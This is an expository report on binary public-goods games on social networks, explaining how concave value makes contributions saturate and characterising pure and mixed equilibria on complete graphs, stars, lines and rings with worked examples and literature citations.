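# Public-goods games on social networks and the saturation of contributions under concave value

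## The game: players, links, contributions and payoffs

A public-goods game on a network models people who each decide whether to pay for something that also benefits the people around them. Economists call a good public when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and keeping others from using it is costly or impossible. Street lighting is the usual example. On a network, the good is public only locally, benefiting the person who pays and those directly linked to that person. A person who pays is a contributor, and one who benefits from what others have paid for without paying is a free rider.

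Vaccination and crime reporting are recurring examples in the literature. Vaccination takes time, causes discomfort and sometimes costs money, but it lowers the risk of infection for people nearby, vaccinated or not. *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions* explains that it meets both tests of a public good, so people have an incentive to skip the vaccine and rely on everyone else's. People report far fewer crimes than occur. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* that reporting a crime takes time and can be dangerous, while the resulting lower crime rate benefits the wider community.

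Neither example is strictly local. Infection travels along chains of contacts, so the vaccination of a friend's friend also offers some protection. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* models those chains in full. Each link is a close contact through which a disease may spread, and people choose whether to vaccinate by comparing their own expected payoffs. When people had few contacts, voluntary vaccination around the known cases contained outbreaks quickly. Above a threshold number of contacts, with the overall infection risk held constant, it failed, and there was a considerable epidemic even though a great many people were vaccinated. The game below includes only the first link of each chain, which simplifies vaccination substantially but keeps the model simple enough to work through by hand.

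### The network and the payoff

The players are the n people in the network, which is a list of the pairs who share a link. A player's neighbours are the people they are linked to, and a player's degree is the number of neighbours they have. All players know the network and choose their contributions at the same time.

Each player i makes one binary choice, x_i. It equals 1 if the player contributes and 0 if not. Write n_i for the number of i's neighbours who contribute. Then x_i + n_i is the number of contributions within i's reach, i's own included, and player i's payoff is

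u_i = g(x_i + n_i) − c·x_i

The value function g gives what the contributions within reach are worth to the player. Yu and colleagues assume, as economists usually do for public goods, that g never falls as contributions rise. Only contributors incur the fixed cost c, which is the same however many others contribute.

The formula does not include degree. A player with ten neighbours, two of whom contribute, receives as much as a player with only two neighbours, both of whom contribute. Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues (2009), in *Network Games*, state this as a general property: adding a link to somebody who does nothing does not change a player's payoff. The property fails when people respond to the *share* of their friends who do something, as with some fashions and technologies, so such games need a different formula.

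Player i's payoff u_i also leaves out the benefit that i's contribution brings to the neighbours, which appears only in their payoffs. *Altruism Design in Networked Public Goods Games* (2021) includes this benefit by assuming that people care about each other and adding to each player's payoff a weighted sum of the value that the neighbours enjoy. In the basic game these weights are zero, which leads to free riding.

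### Best responses in a game of two

A player who contributes raises the number of contributions within reach from n_i to n_i + 1, for a marginal gain of Δg(n_i) = g(n_i + 1) − g(n_i). A player's best response is the choice that gives the highest payoff, taking everyone else's choices as given. In this game, it is to contribute if Δg(n_i) is larger than c and not to contribute if it is smaller.

Suppose the only players are Ada and Ben, who are neighbours. Each receives a value of 0 if neither contributes, 10 if one of them does and 14 if both do. Contributing costs the contributor 6. The table lists Ada's payoff first and Ben's second.

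| | Ben contributes | Ben does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada contributes** | 8, 8 | 4, 10 |
| **Ada does not** | 10, 4 | 0, 0 |

If Ben contributes nothing, Ada's contribution is worth 10 to her and costs 6, so she makes it. If Ben contributes, hers would add only 4, so she keeps her money. Ben reasons the same way about Ada.

A pure Nash equilibrium is a choice for every player, without randomising, such that each choice is a best response to the others, meaning nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. Two of the four cells in the table are equilibria, the ones in which one player contributes and the other free-rides. If neither contributes, either would gain 4 by starting, and if both contribute, either would gain 2 by stopping. The payoffs don't determine which of the two players contributes.

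In either equilibrium, the free rider gets 10 and the contributor gets 4, for a total of 14. If both contributed, the total would be 16, because the second contribution would cost 6 and add 8, split equally between the contributor and the neighbour. The free rider still does not contribute, because their own gain of 4 would be less than the cost of 6.

The players' choices depend on how the cost compares with the marginal gains of 10 and 4. At a cost of 3, both contribute and there is no free riding. At a cost of 12, neither contributes, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both contributed (2 each instead of 0). This is the prisoner's dilemma, which many people have in mind when they hear of a public-goods game. In the standard laboratory version, every contribution adds the same amount, which is less than it costs the giver, so a selfish player gives nothing regardless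 of the others. At a cost of 6, by contrast, Ada would contribute if Ben did not, but she doesn't because he already has. The saturation number k is the number of contributing neighbours at which the marginal gain first falls below the cost. At a cost of 6, k is 1.

Economists call actions of this kind strategic substitutes: the more others contribute, the less a player gains from contributing. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, credit the concept to a 1985 paper by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer. The formal definition, which Jackson and Zenou (2012), in *Games on Networks*, give for games with any ordered set of actions, is that of decreasing differences. Take the payoff from a higher action minus the payoff from a lower one, and require that this difference never grow when other players raise their actions. With only two actions the difference is

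[g(n_i + 1) − c] − g(n_i) = Δg(n_i) − c

The cost is the same at every n_i, so the condition depends only on g. Contributions are strategic substitutes exactly when g is concave, meaning that the marginal gains never rise as contributions accumulate. If the marginal gains rise instead, each contribution makes the next more attractive, and contributions are strategic complements. Joining a protest can have this property, since a second protester may add more value than the first.

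Strategic substitutes are different from positive externalities, which mean only that a player is better off when neighbours contribute. Games of strategic substitutes and games of strategic complements can both have positive externalities. Ada benefits if Ben gets vaccinated or joins her at a protest, but his vaccination gives her less reason to get vaccinated, while his joining the protest gives her more reason to go.

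Suppose a third person, Cleo, is linked to Ben but not to Ada, so that the three form a line with Ben in the middle, and the cost of contributing is still 6. If only Ben contributes, everyone has access to one contribution and nobody wants to change. If Ada and Cleo contribute and Ben does not, nobody wants to change either, because Ada and Cleo each have only their own contribution and Ben has access to both. Ada cannot be the only contributor in equilibrium, because her contribution does not reach Cleo, who would then have nothing and would contribute herself. In equilibrium, Ben is therefore either the only contributor or the only free rider. Ada and Cleo are not linked and do not directly affect each other's payoffs, but they always make the same choice in equilibrium because both respond to Ben and he responds to them.

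### Where the model came from

The theory of voluntary giving began without networks. In the model of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, each person divides an income between private consumption and a gift, of any size, to one good that everybody shares. Under weak assumptions, this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. A small redistribution of wealth among the people who give leaves the total amount of the good unchanged. Those who gain wealth give more and those who lose it give less, and the two changes cancel exactly so long as the same people go on giving. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review this result, which Warr first established in 1983. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, list a related result among the paper's surprises: if a government taxes the givers by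 a lump sum and spends the money on the good, private gifts fall by the full amount. Substitution between people's contributions was thus already central to the theory, but each gift benefited everyone, regardless of who gave it.

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, had by then studied the all-or-nothing choice. Each person in their game either makes a fixed contribution or does not, and the group gets the good only if enough people contribute. They found that exactly the required number contributing is an equilibrium, with or without a rule that refunds contributions when the effort fails. In the notation above, their g is flat except for a jump at the required number, so it is not concave when the good needs two or more contributors. If the good needs five people and four have contributed, the fifth has a strong reason to contribute.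 If nobody has contributed, a single contribution achieves nothing, so without a refund the group can be stuck at zero. With concave value, the first contribution is worth the most, so a group in which nobody contributes is stable only if even that contribution is worth less than it costs.

When one contributor is enough, the threshold game becomes the best-shot game, a name that goes back to Hirshleifer (1983). Jackson and Zenou illustrate it with a book that is easy to lend. A person would rather borrow a friend's copy than buy one, but would rather buy one than go without.

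Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) introduced the network in *Public goods in networks*, which studies goods that people cannot withhold from those linked to them socially or geographically. Players choose any amount of effort from zero upwards. Value is a strictly concave function of a player's own effort plus that of the neighbours, and each unit of effort costs the same. Bramoullé and Kranton found that every network has an equilibrium in which some people contribute and others free ride. Galeotti and colleagues later used a yes-or-no version of this model, with best-shot values, as the opening example of their theory, and suggested that "yes" could mean getting vaccinated or acquiring information.

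Yu and colleagues gave the binary game the general form used here. They kept the sum x_i + n_i inside the value function, restricted the choice to 0 or 1, and let each player have a separate value function g_i and cost c_i. They also dropped the requirement that value be concave, because other researchers had needed S-shaped value for incentives in peer-to-peer file sharing, a single step for best-shot games, and convex value for social unrest. They mainly studied how hard it is to tell whether such a game has a pure equilibrium and to find one. These problems are hard for the general game, and much of the difficulty comes from the shapes of g they allowed. The game with saturating contributions takes its yes-or-no choice from Yu and colleagues and its concave value from Bramoullé and Kranton.

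*On Binary Networked Public Goods Game with Altruism* (2022) builds on the binary form and adds mask wearing and social distancing to the decisions that fit it.

### Conventions

From here on, unless stated otherwise, all players have the same g and the same c, nobody has a link to themselves, and links run both ways, so if Ada benefits from Ben's contribution, Ben benefits from hers. A model of influence or information might well need one-way links.

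Every neighbour counts equally, and a neighbour's contribution is worth as much to a player as the player's own. This assumption may not hold for a vaccine, which presumably protects its recipient more than the recipient's friends. Bramoullé and Kranton, in their 2015 survey, relax the assumption by multiplying the neighbours' contributions by a weight before adding them to the player's own. *Altruism Design in Networked Public Goods Games* relaxes it by making x_i and n_i separate inputs to the value function, which allows any relation between them.

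Finally, the cost c never equals a marginal gain, so no player is ever exactly indifferent. Ties would be rare if costs and values could be any real numbers, but when they occur, the equilibria can depend on how the definition treats indifferent players. If the cost in Ada and Ben's game is 4, then once Ben contributes, Ada's own contribution is worth exactly what it costs. Under the definition of equilibrium given above, the game then has three equilibria, two with a single contributor and one in which both contribute. *Inducing Equilibria in Networked Public Goods Games through Network Structure Modification* (2020) uses a stricter definition, under which an indifferent player must contribute, so only the equilibrium in which both contribute remains. Yu and colleagues built a tie-breaking rule into an earlier version of their paper and later corrected it as a mistake.

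## Why contributions stop: shrinking marginal gains against a fixed cost

A player with n_i contributing neighbours contributes if and only if the marginal gain Δg(n_i) exceeds the cost c. For an arbitrary value function, a player might contribute when no neighbour does, stop when one does and start again when two do.

When value is concave, marginal gains never rise, so once they fall below the cost c, at the saturation number k, they stay below it. A player therefore contributes when fewer than k neighbours do and free-rides otherwise. This rule depends on g and c only through k, so two games with the same k have the same pure equilibria on every network.

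In the example g(m) = 10(1 − 0.5^m), each contribution closes half of the remaining gap to 10. The last column of the table lists 20 times the marginal gain, for use below.

| Contributions m | Value g(m) | Marginal gain Δg(m) | 20·Δg(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 25 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 0.625 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 0.313 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 9.69 | 0.156 | 3.13 |
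| 6 | 9.84 | 0.078 | 1.56 |
| 7 | 9.92 | 0.039 | 0.78 |

At a cost of 1, a player with two contributing neighbours gains 1.25 by contributing, but a player with three would gain only 0.625, so k is 3. k depends only on the ratio of value to cost. Because the marginal gains here halve at each step, halving the cost (or doubling the value) raises k by one. At any cost above 5, k is 0 and nobody contributes.

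### When everyone is linked to everyone

The simplest network links every player to every other. Suppose M of its n players contribute. Each contributor has M − 1 contributing neighbours and will keep contributing only if M − 1 is less than k, so M can be at most k. Each free rider has M contributing neighbours and will keep free-riding only if M is at least k. In equilibrium, therefore, exactly k players contribute, or all n if n is less than k.

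In the example, exactly three people contribute in any group of four or more. They can be any three members, so a group of 20 has 1,140 pure equilibria. Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, calls such outcomes "determinate in macro, but not in micro", meaning that the theory predicts how many people contribute but not which ones.

Group size makes no difference here because one person's use of the good leaves no less for others, so the first contribution is worth as much to a member of a huge group as to somebody living alone. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups are worse at supplying collective goods, partly because each member receives only a small fraction of what they provide. Hovi points out that this reasoning applies only to goods that people use up, such as a pie. If the group in the example had to divide the value equally, a first contribution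 would bring its maker 5/n. In a group of four that is 1.25, enough to cover the cost of 1, but in a group of six it is about 0.83 and nobody contributes.

The whole group also spends less on the good than it is worth to any single member. Each of the first k marginal gains exceeds c, so their sum exceeds kc, the group's total spending. This sum is g(k) − g(0), the value of the good to one person. In the example, the group spends 3 on a good worth 8.75 to each member.

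A planner maximizing the total payoff would count the gain to everyone. In *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*, Peña and Nöldeke (2023) show that for groups like this one, with a fixed cost, one more contribution raises the total payoff if n·Δg(m) is greater than c. With 20 players, the seventh contribution adds 1.56 in total and costs 1, while an eighth would add only 0.78. The total payoff is therefore highest with seven contributors, at about 191, compared with 172 in equilibrium. Even the seven contributors would be better off than the free riders are when only three contribute (8.92 against 8.75). Seven contributors are not an equilibrium, though, because any one of them could save 1 by stopping and would lose less than 0.08 in value.

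The optimal number of contributors grows by one each time the group doubles in size, while the equilibrium number stays at three. The factor n also appears when people can choose how much to give. *Production Targets and Free Disposal in the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Myatt and Wallace, 2005) opens with a model of this kind, in which each person gives until their own marginal benefit equals their marginal cost, whereas the optimum requires n times that benefit to equal the cost.

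### Other shapes of value

A best-response pattern is a list of zeros and ones giving a player's best choice for each number of contributing neighbours, starting from zero. The table below gives typical patterns for a fully linked group of six, where a player can have zero to five contributing neighbours. Except in the linear case, the cost lies between the smallest and largest marginal gains.

| Shape of value | Best-response pattern | Contributors in a pure equilibrium |
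|---|---|---|
| Concave, k = 3 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | three |
| Linear | all ones or all zeros | everybody or nobody, depending on the cost |
| Convex | 0 0 0 1 1 1 | nobody or everybody |
| Step at the fourth contribution | 0 0 0 1 0 0 | nobody or four |
| S-shaped | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | nobody or four |

With linear value, each contribution adds the same amount, so a player's choice does not depend on what others do. Identical players therefore all make the same choice, so contributors and free riders do not coexist. *Stable Heterogeneity for the Production of Diffusible Factors in Cell Populations* likewise explains that when cells can release a useful molecule into their surroundings, a linear benefit gives one type, either producers or non-producers, the advantage at every mix of the two. A stable mixture requires a non-linear benefit and a cost that is not too high.

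Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, contrast concave and convex value with an example about calling city hall to report a pothole. In a middle-class area, the first call gives a 0.4 probability of repair, and the next five raise it to 0.7, 0.8, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90. In a poor area with little political influence, the first 20 calls bring the probability only to 0.01 and the next 20 to 0.1, but 20 more bring it to 0.9. Suppose a call costs each resident a fortieth of what the repair is worth to them, so that calling is worthwhile only if it adds more than 0.025 to the probability. In the middle-class area, five people call and the sixth does not, because a sixth call would add only 0.02. In the poor area, nobody wants to start because the early calls add far less than 0.025 each, although after the fortieth call each of the next 20 would add 0.04 on average.

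When value is concave, people stop contributing too early because others have already contributed. Convex value makes contributions strategic complements, so people may never start because nobody else has. At intermediate costs, the group then has one equilibrium in which nobody contributes and another in which everybody does.

When value is a step function, a player has a reason to contribute only if exactly one more contribution is needed. If the step comes at the first contribution, the game is the best-shot game and value is still concave. If it comes at the last, everyone must contribute for anyone to benefit, and value is convex. When players can choose how much to give, the corresponding goods have a level equal to the largest gift and the smallest gift, respectively. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, show that in the smallest-gift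 case, everyone giving the same amount is an equilibrium as long as that amount is no more than the lowest level any player would prefer. Nobody gains by giving more than the others, since the smallest gift determines the level of the good.

When value is S-shaped, marginal gains rise during a slow start and then fall as value saturates. A player may therefore want to contribute only when enough others do, but not too many. Without the initial rise in marginal gains, value is concave. On networks with missing links, a game with non-concave value may have no pure equilibrium.

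Rules can determine the shape of g. Myatt and Wallace discuss committees that need a quorum, where a meeting with too few members produces no decision, even though a small meeting could have produced a passable one. A quorum turns a concave value function into something closer to a step function. Suppose that in the example group of 20, contributions produced nothing unless at least seven people contributed. With exactly seven contributors, any one who withdrew would lose a value of 9.92 and save only the cost of 1, so seven contributors would be an equilibrium. Zero contributors would also be an equilibrium, since a lone contributor would bear the cost of 1 and produce nothing.

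### Whole-group goods, unequal players and ties

When the value of the good depends on contributions from the whole group, the network has no effect because everyone responds to the same total. Exactly k people contribute, as in the fully linked group. The number of contributors can be very different for the same k when value depends only on contributions in each person's neighbourhood. For example, suppose 20 people with k = 3 stand in a circle, and each benefits only from their own contribution and those of the two people beside them. Nobody can have three contributing neighbours, so all 20 contribute. The planner's calculation also changes, because each contribution benefits three people instead of 20.

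Suppose everyone is linked but players differ in cost or value, so that each player i has a saturation number k_i. With concave value there is still exactly one possible number of contributors. It is the largest M such that at least M players have saturation numbers of M or more, the same rule that gives a researcher's h-index from citation counts. Players with k_i above M contribute, those with k_i below M free-ride, and those with k_i equal to M fill any remaining places.

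For instance, if five players have the example's value function and costs of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 6, their saturation numbers are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so M is 2 and the two players with the lowest costs contribute. This equilibrium is unique, whereas with identical players any two could have been the contributors. Yu and colleagues give a method for fully linked groups that does not need concavity. For each possible number of contributors, it counts the players who would have to contribute, those who would have to abstain and those who could do either. The number of steps grows only with the square of the group's size.

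Large differences between players can lead one of them to provide a good that equal players would not. In another example from Oliver and colleagues, a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes needs $100,000 for a lawyer to stop the city from closing its school, which would lower the value of each home by $20,000. No owner of a single home would pay the whole bill. A developer with 50 unsold houses would pay it to avoid losing $1 million, and everyone else could free-ride.

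Oliver and colleagues also let people decide in turn, each seeing what others have already given. With concave value, the order matters. In the example of the pothole in the middle-class area, a call might cost 2 and three residents might value the repair at 25, 25 and 6. If the two most interested residents decide first, both call and the third does not, which leaves the probability of repair at 0.7. If the least interested resident decides first, that resident calls, because the first call is worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 to them, more than the call costs. The other two then call as well, since even the third call is worth 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 to each of them, and the probability reaches 0.8. Contributions are highest when the least interested go first. But a person with little interest who foresees this would rather wait, and Oliver and colleagues expect concave value to lead to this sort of manoeuvring.

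Finally, when the cost equals a marginal gain, the number of contributors is ambiguous, as it was for Ada and Ben. At a cost of 1.25, the fully linked group in the example has some equilibria with two contributors and some with three. At 1.24 every equilibrium has three contributors, and at 1.26 every equilibrium has two.

### Randomised choices

In a group of identical strangers, nothing settles which three should contribute. Nöldeke and Peña (2020) use this lack of distinct roles to justify studying equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy, in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*. When k is at least 1 but smaller than the group size, these equilibria require randomising, because each person would want to stop if everyone contributed for certain and to start if nobody did.

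Let each of the n players in a fully linked group contribute with probability p, independently of the others. A player is willing to randomise only if contributing and free-riding have the same expected payoff, so the expected marginal gain must equal the cost:

Σ C(n−1, m) · p^m · (1−p)^(n−1−m) · Δg(m) = c

Here m runs from 0 to n − 1, and the terms in front of Δg(m) give the probability that exactly m of the other n − 1 players contribute. As p rises from 0 to 1, the left side falls steadily from Δg(0), which is above c, to Δg(n − 1), which is below c, so exactly one p solves the equation. The left side falls because a higher p makes larger numbers of contributors more likely, and with concave value the marginal gains are smaller at those numbers.

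Peña and Nöldeke show that this equilibrium is also evolutionarily stable, meaning that if a whole population behaves this way, a rare individual who behaves differently does worse.

For g(m) = 10(1 − 0.5^m) and c = 1, the equation reduces to 5(1 − p/2)^(n−1) = 1. With 20 players, p is about 0.16 and the expected number of contributors is 3.25, slightly more than the three in a pure equilibrium. But the number of contributors now varies by chance, and about 3 percent of the time nobody contributes. Because value is concave, an extra contributor adds less than a missing one takes away, so the average payoff is 8, lower than the 8.6 in the pure equilibrium.

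In the best-shot game the solution is especially simple. Let the benefit be 1 and the cost c be between 0 and 1. A player's contribution matters only if none of the other n − 1 players contribute, so the condition is

(1 − p)^(n−1) = c, which gives 1 − p = c^(1/(n−1))

The probability that nobody contributes is (1 − p)^n, or c^(n/(n−1)). As n grows, the exponent falls towards 1, and since c is less than 1, the probability rises towards c. At a cost of 0.2, the probability is 0.04 with two players, 0.13 with five and 0.18 with 20. It equals a player's own chance of abstaining multiplied by the chance that all the others abstain. The first goes up as the group grows, while the second must stay at c.

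The sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced this version of the game in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. A larger group is more likely to fail, but Nöldeke and Peña note that the equilibrium payoff does not depend on group size. Contributing guarantees a payoff of 1 − c, and players who randomise must be indifferent between contributing and free-riding. In larger groups, each player's smaller chance of contributing exactly offsets the greater risk of getting nothing.

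Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, contrast this prediction with Wikipedia, blood banks and bone marrow registries, which all rely on very large groups of volunteers. They suggest that some people prefer to do a good deed themselves even when somebody else would do it. In this report's terms, such people have no saturation number, because part of their gain from contributing does not shrink as others contribute. A large group is likely to include some of them.

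Randomising is even riskier if the good needs more than one contributor. Nöldeke and Peña study step value with a threshold of t contributors, more than one but fewer than the whole group. A contribution matters only if exactly t − 1 others contribute, and the probability of that rises and then falls as p goes from 0 to 1. If the cost is low enough, two values of p satisfy the indifference condition, and p = 0 is always an equilibrium too. With four players, two required contributors, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.2, the three equilibria are p = 0, about 0.08 and about 0.69. In the best equilibrium, the expected payoff and the chance of success both fall as the group grows. If the good needs six contributors at the same cost, the only equilibrium of this kind in a group of more than 22 is the one in which nobody contributes.

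Concave value avoids that collapse, but equilibria can still be inefficient. In 1990, Gradstein and Nitzan, whose work Peña and Nöldeke extend, analysed the binary game with concave value and a fixed cost. They found that pure equilibria are inefficient and provide too little of the good, as in the older theory with divisible gifts. Symmetric mixed equilibria are also inefficient, but they can provide too much of the good, even on average.

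Now suppose one contribution is worth 10 each to Ada and Ben, two are worth 10.5 each, and contributing costs 2. The best outcome has a single contributor, because a second contribution would add only 1 in total. (With only two players, this is also a pure equilibrium, so the shortfall in pure equilibria can be zero.) In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each contributes with probability 0.84. They make 1.68 contributions on average, and the good is worth an average of 10.11 to each, more than the 10 in the best outcome. But their combined payoff is 16.8 instead of 18, because they often both contribute and occasionally neither does.

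Gradstein and Nitzan proved that underprovision returns if the group is large enough, if the marginal gains are stable enough, or if the cost is low or high enough. It also returns if identical players must use identical strategies. The planner must then pick one probability of contributing for both Ada and Ben. The best is 0.95, above the 0.84 that they choose in equilibrium. Peña and Nöldeke proved that, for every shape of value considered above, players at any stable symmetric equilibrium contribute with a lower probability than the best common one, unless both probabilities are 1.

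## Which sets of contributors are stable

In a fully linked group, any k players can be the contributors. When links are missing, the contributors' positions also matter, because each contribution reaches only part of the network. A pure equilibrium therefore corresponds to a particular set D of contributors.

If all players have the saturation number k, D is the set of contributors in a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when it is both k-dependent and k-dominating. D is k-dependent if every member has at most k − 1 neighbours in D, and k-dominating if every player outside D has at least k neighbours in D. *Favaron's Theorem, k-Dependence, and Tuza's Conjecture* (Puleo, 2014) takes these graph-theory definitions from Fink and Jacobson.

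The proof uses only the rule that a player's best response is to contribute when fewer than k neighbours do and to free-ride otherwise. Suppose D is an equilibrium. Contributing is a best response for each member of D, so each has at most k − 1 contributing neighbours, and D is k-dependent. Free-riding is a best response for each player outside D, so each has at least k contributing neighbours, and D is k-dominating. Conversely, if D has both properties, every member has fewer than k contributing neighbours and every outsider has at least k, so nobody gains by changing their choice.

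A k-dependent set remains k-dependent when a member leaves, and a k-dominating set remains k-dominating when someone joins. The empty set is always k-dependent, and the whole network is always k-dominating. An equilibrium must have both properties, so it needs enough contributors to be k-dominating but not so many that it is no longer k-dependent.

This description depends on concave value, which gives a single cut-off, so the number of contributing neighbours has only an upper limit for contributors and only a lower limit for free riders. *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs* (Gilboa and Nisan, 2022) states the equilibrium condition for an arbitrary best-response pattern T as x_i = T(n_i) for every player i. If the pattern is 0 0 1 1 0 0, for example, contributors must have two or three contributing neighbours, while free riders must have fewer than two or more than three.

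The saturation number also limits how contributors can cluster. When k is 2, a contributor can have at most one contributing neighbour, so contributors occur alone or in linked pairs. When k is 3, they can also form longer lines and closed loops (Gairing, Hedetniemi and Jacobs, *Self-Stabilizing Maximal k-Dependent Sets in Linear Time*). That paper's k is one lower, because it allows each member of a k-dependent set up to k neighbours in the set. *Maximal k-Independent Sets in Graphs* (Blidia, Chellali and colleagues, 2008) uses the same limit of k − 1 as Puleo but calls the sets k-independent.

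### The best-shot game

When k is 1, no two contributors can be neighbours, and every free rider needs at least one contributing neighbour. A set in which no two members are linked is an independent set, and it is maximal if everyone outside it is linked to at least one member. The equilibria of the best-shot game are therefore exactly the maximal independent sets.

In an equilibrium, the contributors form an independent set and every outsider has a neighbour in it, so no outsider can join and the set is maximal. Conversely, every outsider to a maximal independent set has a neighbour in it, because an outsider without one could join. Puleo credits this second step to Ore. In economics, Jackson and Zenou trace the connection to Bramoullé and Kranton, who found the same sets in their game with divisible effort.

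In *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game*, Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2010) suggest applying the game to towns deciding whether to provide a library or a fire brigade. Two towns are linked if they are close enough that a library in one makes a library in the other undesirable. In equilibrium, no two linked towns both have libraries, and every town without one is linked to a town that has one.

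Jackson and Zenou give a simple way to build such an equilibrium. They pick any player as a contributor and make all of that player's neighbours free riders. They then repeat this with any player who has no role yet, until everyone has one. A new contributor is never linked to an earlier one, because the earlier one's neighbours are all free riders already.

The procedure can start with any player, so every player contributes in some equilibrium. Every player with at least one neighbour also free-rides in some equilibrium, because the procedure could start with that neighbour. In the best-shot game, therefore, the network alone determines what a player does only if the player has no neighbours. When k is larger, it can also determine what some players with neighbours do.

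### Stars, lines and rings

In a star, one player, the hub, is linked to all the others, the leaves, who have no other links. Suppose there are at least two leaves and k is 1. If the hub contributes, every leaf has a contributing neighbour and free-rides. If the hub does not contribute, no leaf has a contributing neighbour, so every leaf contributes and the hub free-rides. The only equilibria are therefore one in which only the hub contributes and one in which only the leaves do, all of them. Galeotti and colleagues point out that the best-connected player earns less than the others in the first equilibrium and more in the second.

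When k is 2, only the second equilibrium remains. Each leaf always contributes because it has only one neighbour and so can't have two contributing neighbours. The hub then has at least two contributing neighbours and free-rides.

Ada, Ben and Cleo's line is a star with two leaves. At a cost of 6, either Ben contributes or Ada and Cleo do. If the cost falls to 3 and a third contribution would add only 2, then k is 2. The only equilibrium is now the one in which Ada and Cleo contribute and Ben does not, even though the cost has fallen for Ben too.

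In general, anyone with fewer than k neighbours contributes in every equilibrium, and anyone with at least k such neighbours free-rides in every equilibrium. These fixed choices may determine others, as they do on the star, but they need not determine everyone's choice. Suppose four people stand in a line and k is 2. The two at the ends have one neighbour each, so they always contribute. Each of the two in the middle then has one contributing neighbour and contributes if and only if the other middle person does not. Exactly one of them contributes, and it can be either.

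On a ring, everyone has two neighbours. When k is 2, a free rider needs both neighbours to contribute, so no two free riders can be side by side. A contributor can have at most one contributing neighbour, so there can't be three contributors in a row. One or two contributors therefore sit between each free rider and the next.

For a ring of six, this leaves five equilibria. In two of them, three free riders alternate with three contributors. In the other three, two free riders are opposite each other, with a pair of contributors on either side.

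In a ring of five, every equilibrium has three contributors and two free riders, with one contributor between the free riders on one side and two on the other. There cannot be only one free rider, because that would leave four contributors in a row, or three, because at least two of them would be neighbors. There are five equilibria because the arrangement can start at any of the five places.

The table lists the possible numbers of contributors in a pure equilibrium.

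| Network | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star with four leaves | 1 or 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ring of five | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ring of six | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | 6 |
| Fully linked group of six | 1 | 2 | 3 |

### Identical positions, different choices

All the players on a ring are in the same position, yet when k is 1 or 2, some contribute and others free-ride in every equilibrium. The same is true of any network where everyone has the same degree d and k is at least 1 but no more than d. Everybody contributing is not an equilibrium, because each player would have d contributing neighbours and want to stop. Nobody contributing is not an equilibrium either, because each player would want to start.

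Identical players in identical network positions can get different payoffs, even if they all contribute. On the ring of five, the value function g(m) = 10(1 − 0.5^m) and a cost of 2 give k = 2. The contributor between the two free riders has access to only one contribution and gets 5 − 2 = 3. The other two contributors are neighbours, so each has access to two contributions and gets 7.5 − 2 = 5.5. The free riders each have access to two contributions and bear no cost, so they get 7.5.

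Having the same neighbours is a stronger condition than having the same kind of position. Two unlinked players with exactly the same neighbours always face the same number of contributors, so if they have the same k, they make the same choice in every equilibrium. For example, the leaves of a star all have the centre as their only neighbour, so leaves with the same k always make the same choice.

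### How many equilibria, and of what sizes

The best-shot game can have a great many equilibria on a single network. *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* (Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour, 2009) cites Moon and Moser's 1965 proof that a network of n players has at most 3^(n/3) maximal independent sets. A network of separate triangles reaches this limit. Each triangle has exactly one contributor, who can be any of its three members regardless of who contributes in the other triangles, so thirty people in ten triangles have 3^10 = 59,049 equilibria.

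All of those equilibria have ten contributors, however. A star with 29 leaves also has 30 players but only two best-shot equilibria, one with a single contributor and the other with 29. So the number of equilibria is a poor guide to how much they differ in their number of contributors.

When every player has the same degree d, and k is between 1 and d, counting links gives limits on the number of contributors M. Consider only the links between a contributor and a free rider. Each of the n − M free riders has at least k of these links, and each contributor has at most d, so k(n − M) ≤ dM. At most k − 1 of a contributor's links go to other contributors, so each contributor has at least d − k + 1 links to free riders. Each free rider has at most d links to contributors, so (d − k + 1)M ≤ d(n − M). Rearranging the two inequalities gives

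kn/(d + k) ≤ M ≤ dn/(2d − k + 1)

On a ring with k = 2, a stable set of contributors includes between half and two thirds of the players. For a fixed degree, the number of contributors must grow in proportion to the population, whereas in a fully linked group it stays at k.

In their 2010 paper, Dall'Asta and colleagues listed every best-shot equilibrium of a randomly generated network of 20 players with four neighbours each. They note that the only way to find all the equilibria of such a network is to check each of the roughly one million possible sets of contributors. This one had 128 equilibria:

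| Contributors | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibria | 2 | 25 | 58 | 42 | 1 |

The formula allows four to ten contributors. Covering all 20 people takes at least four because each contribution reaches five people, the contributor and four neighbours. Four are enough only if their contributions never overlap, which happens in two equilibria in this network.

Another of their networks had the same number of players and the same average degree, but some players had many more links than others. It had only 48 equilibria, with between four and 12 contributors. Dall'Asta and colleagues found completely different distributions in other networks from the same two random processes, so the size and average degree of a small network do not determine how its equilibria are distributed.

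### When nobody can join but somebody wants to

In the best-shot game, one can find an equilibrium by adding contributors for as long as the set remains independent. For larger k, adding contributors for as long as the set remains k-dependent produces a maximal k-dependent set, which need not be an equilibrium.

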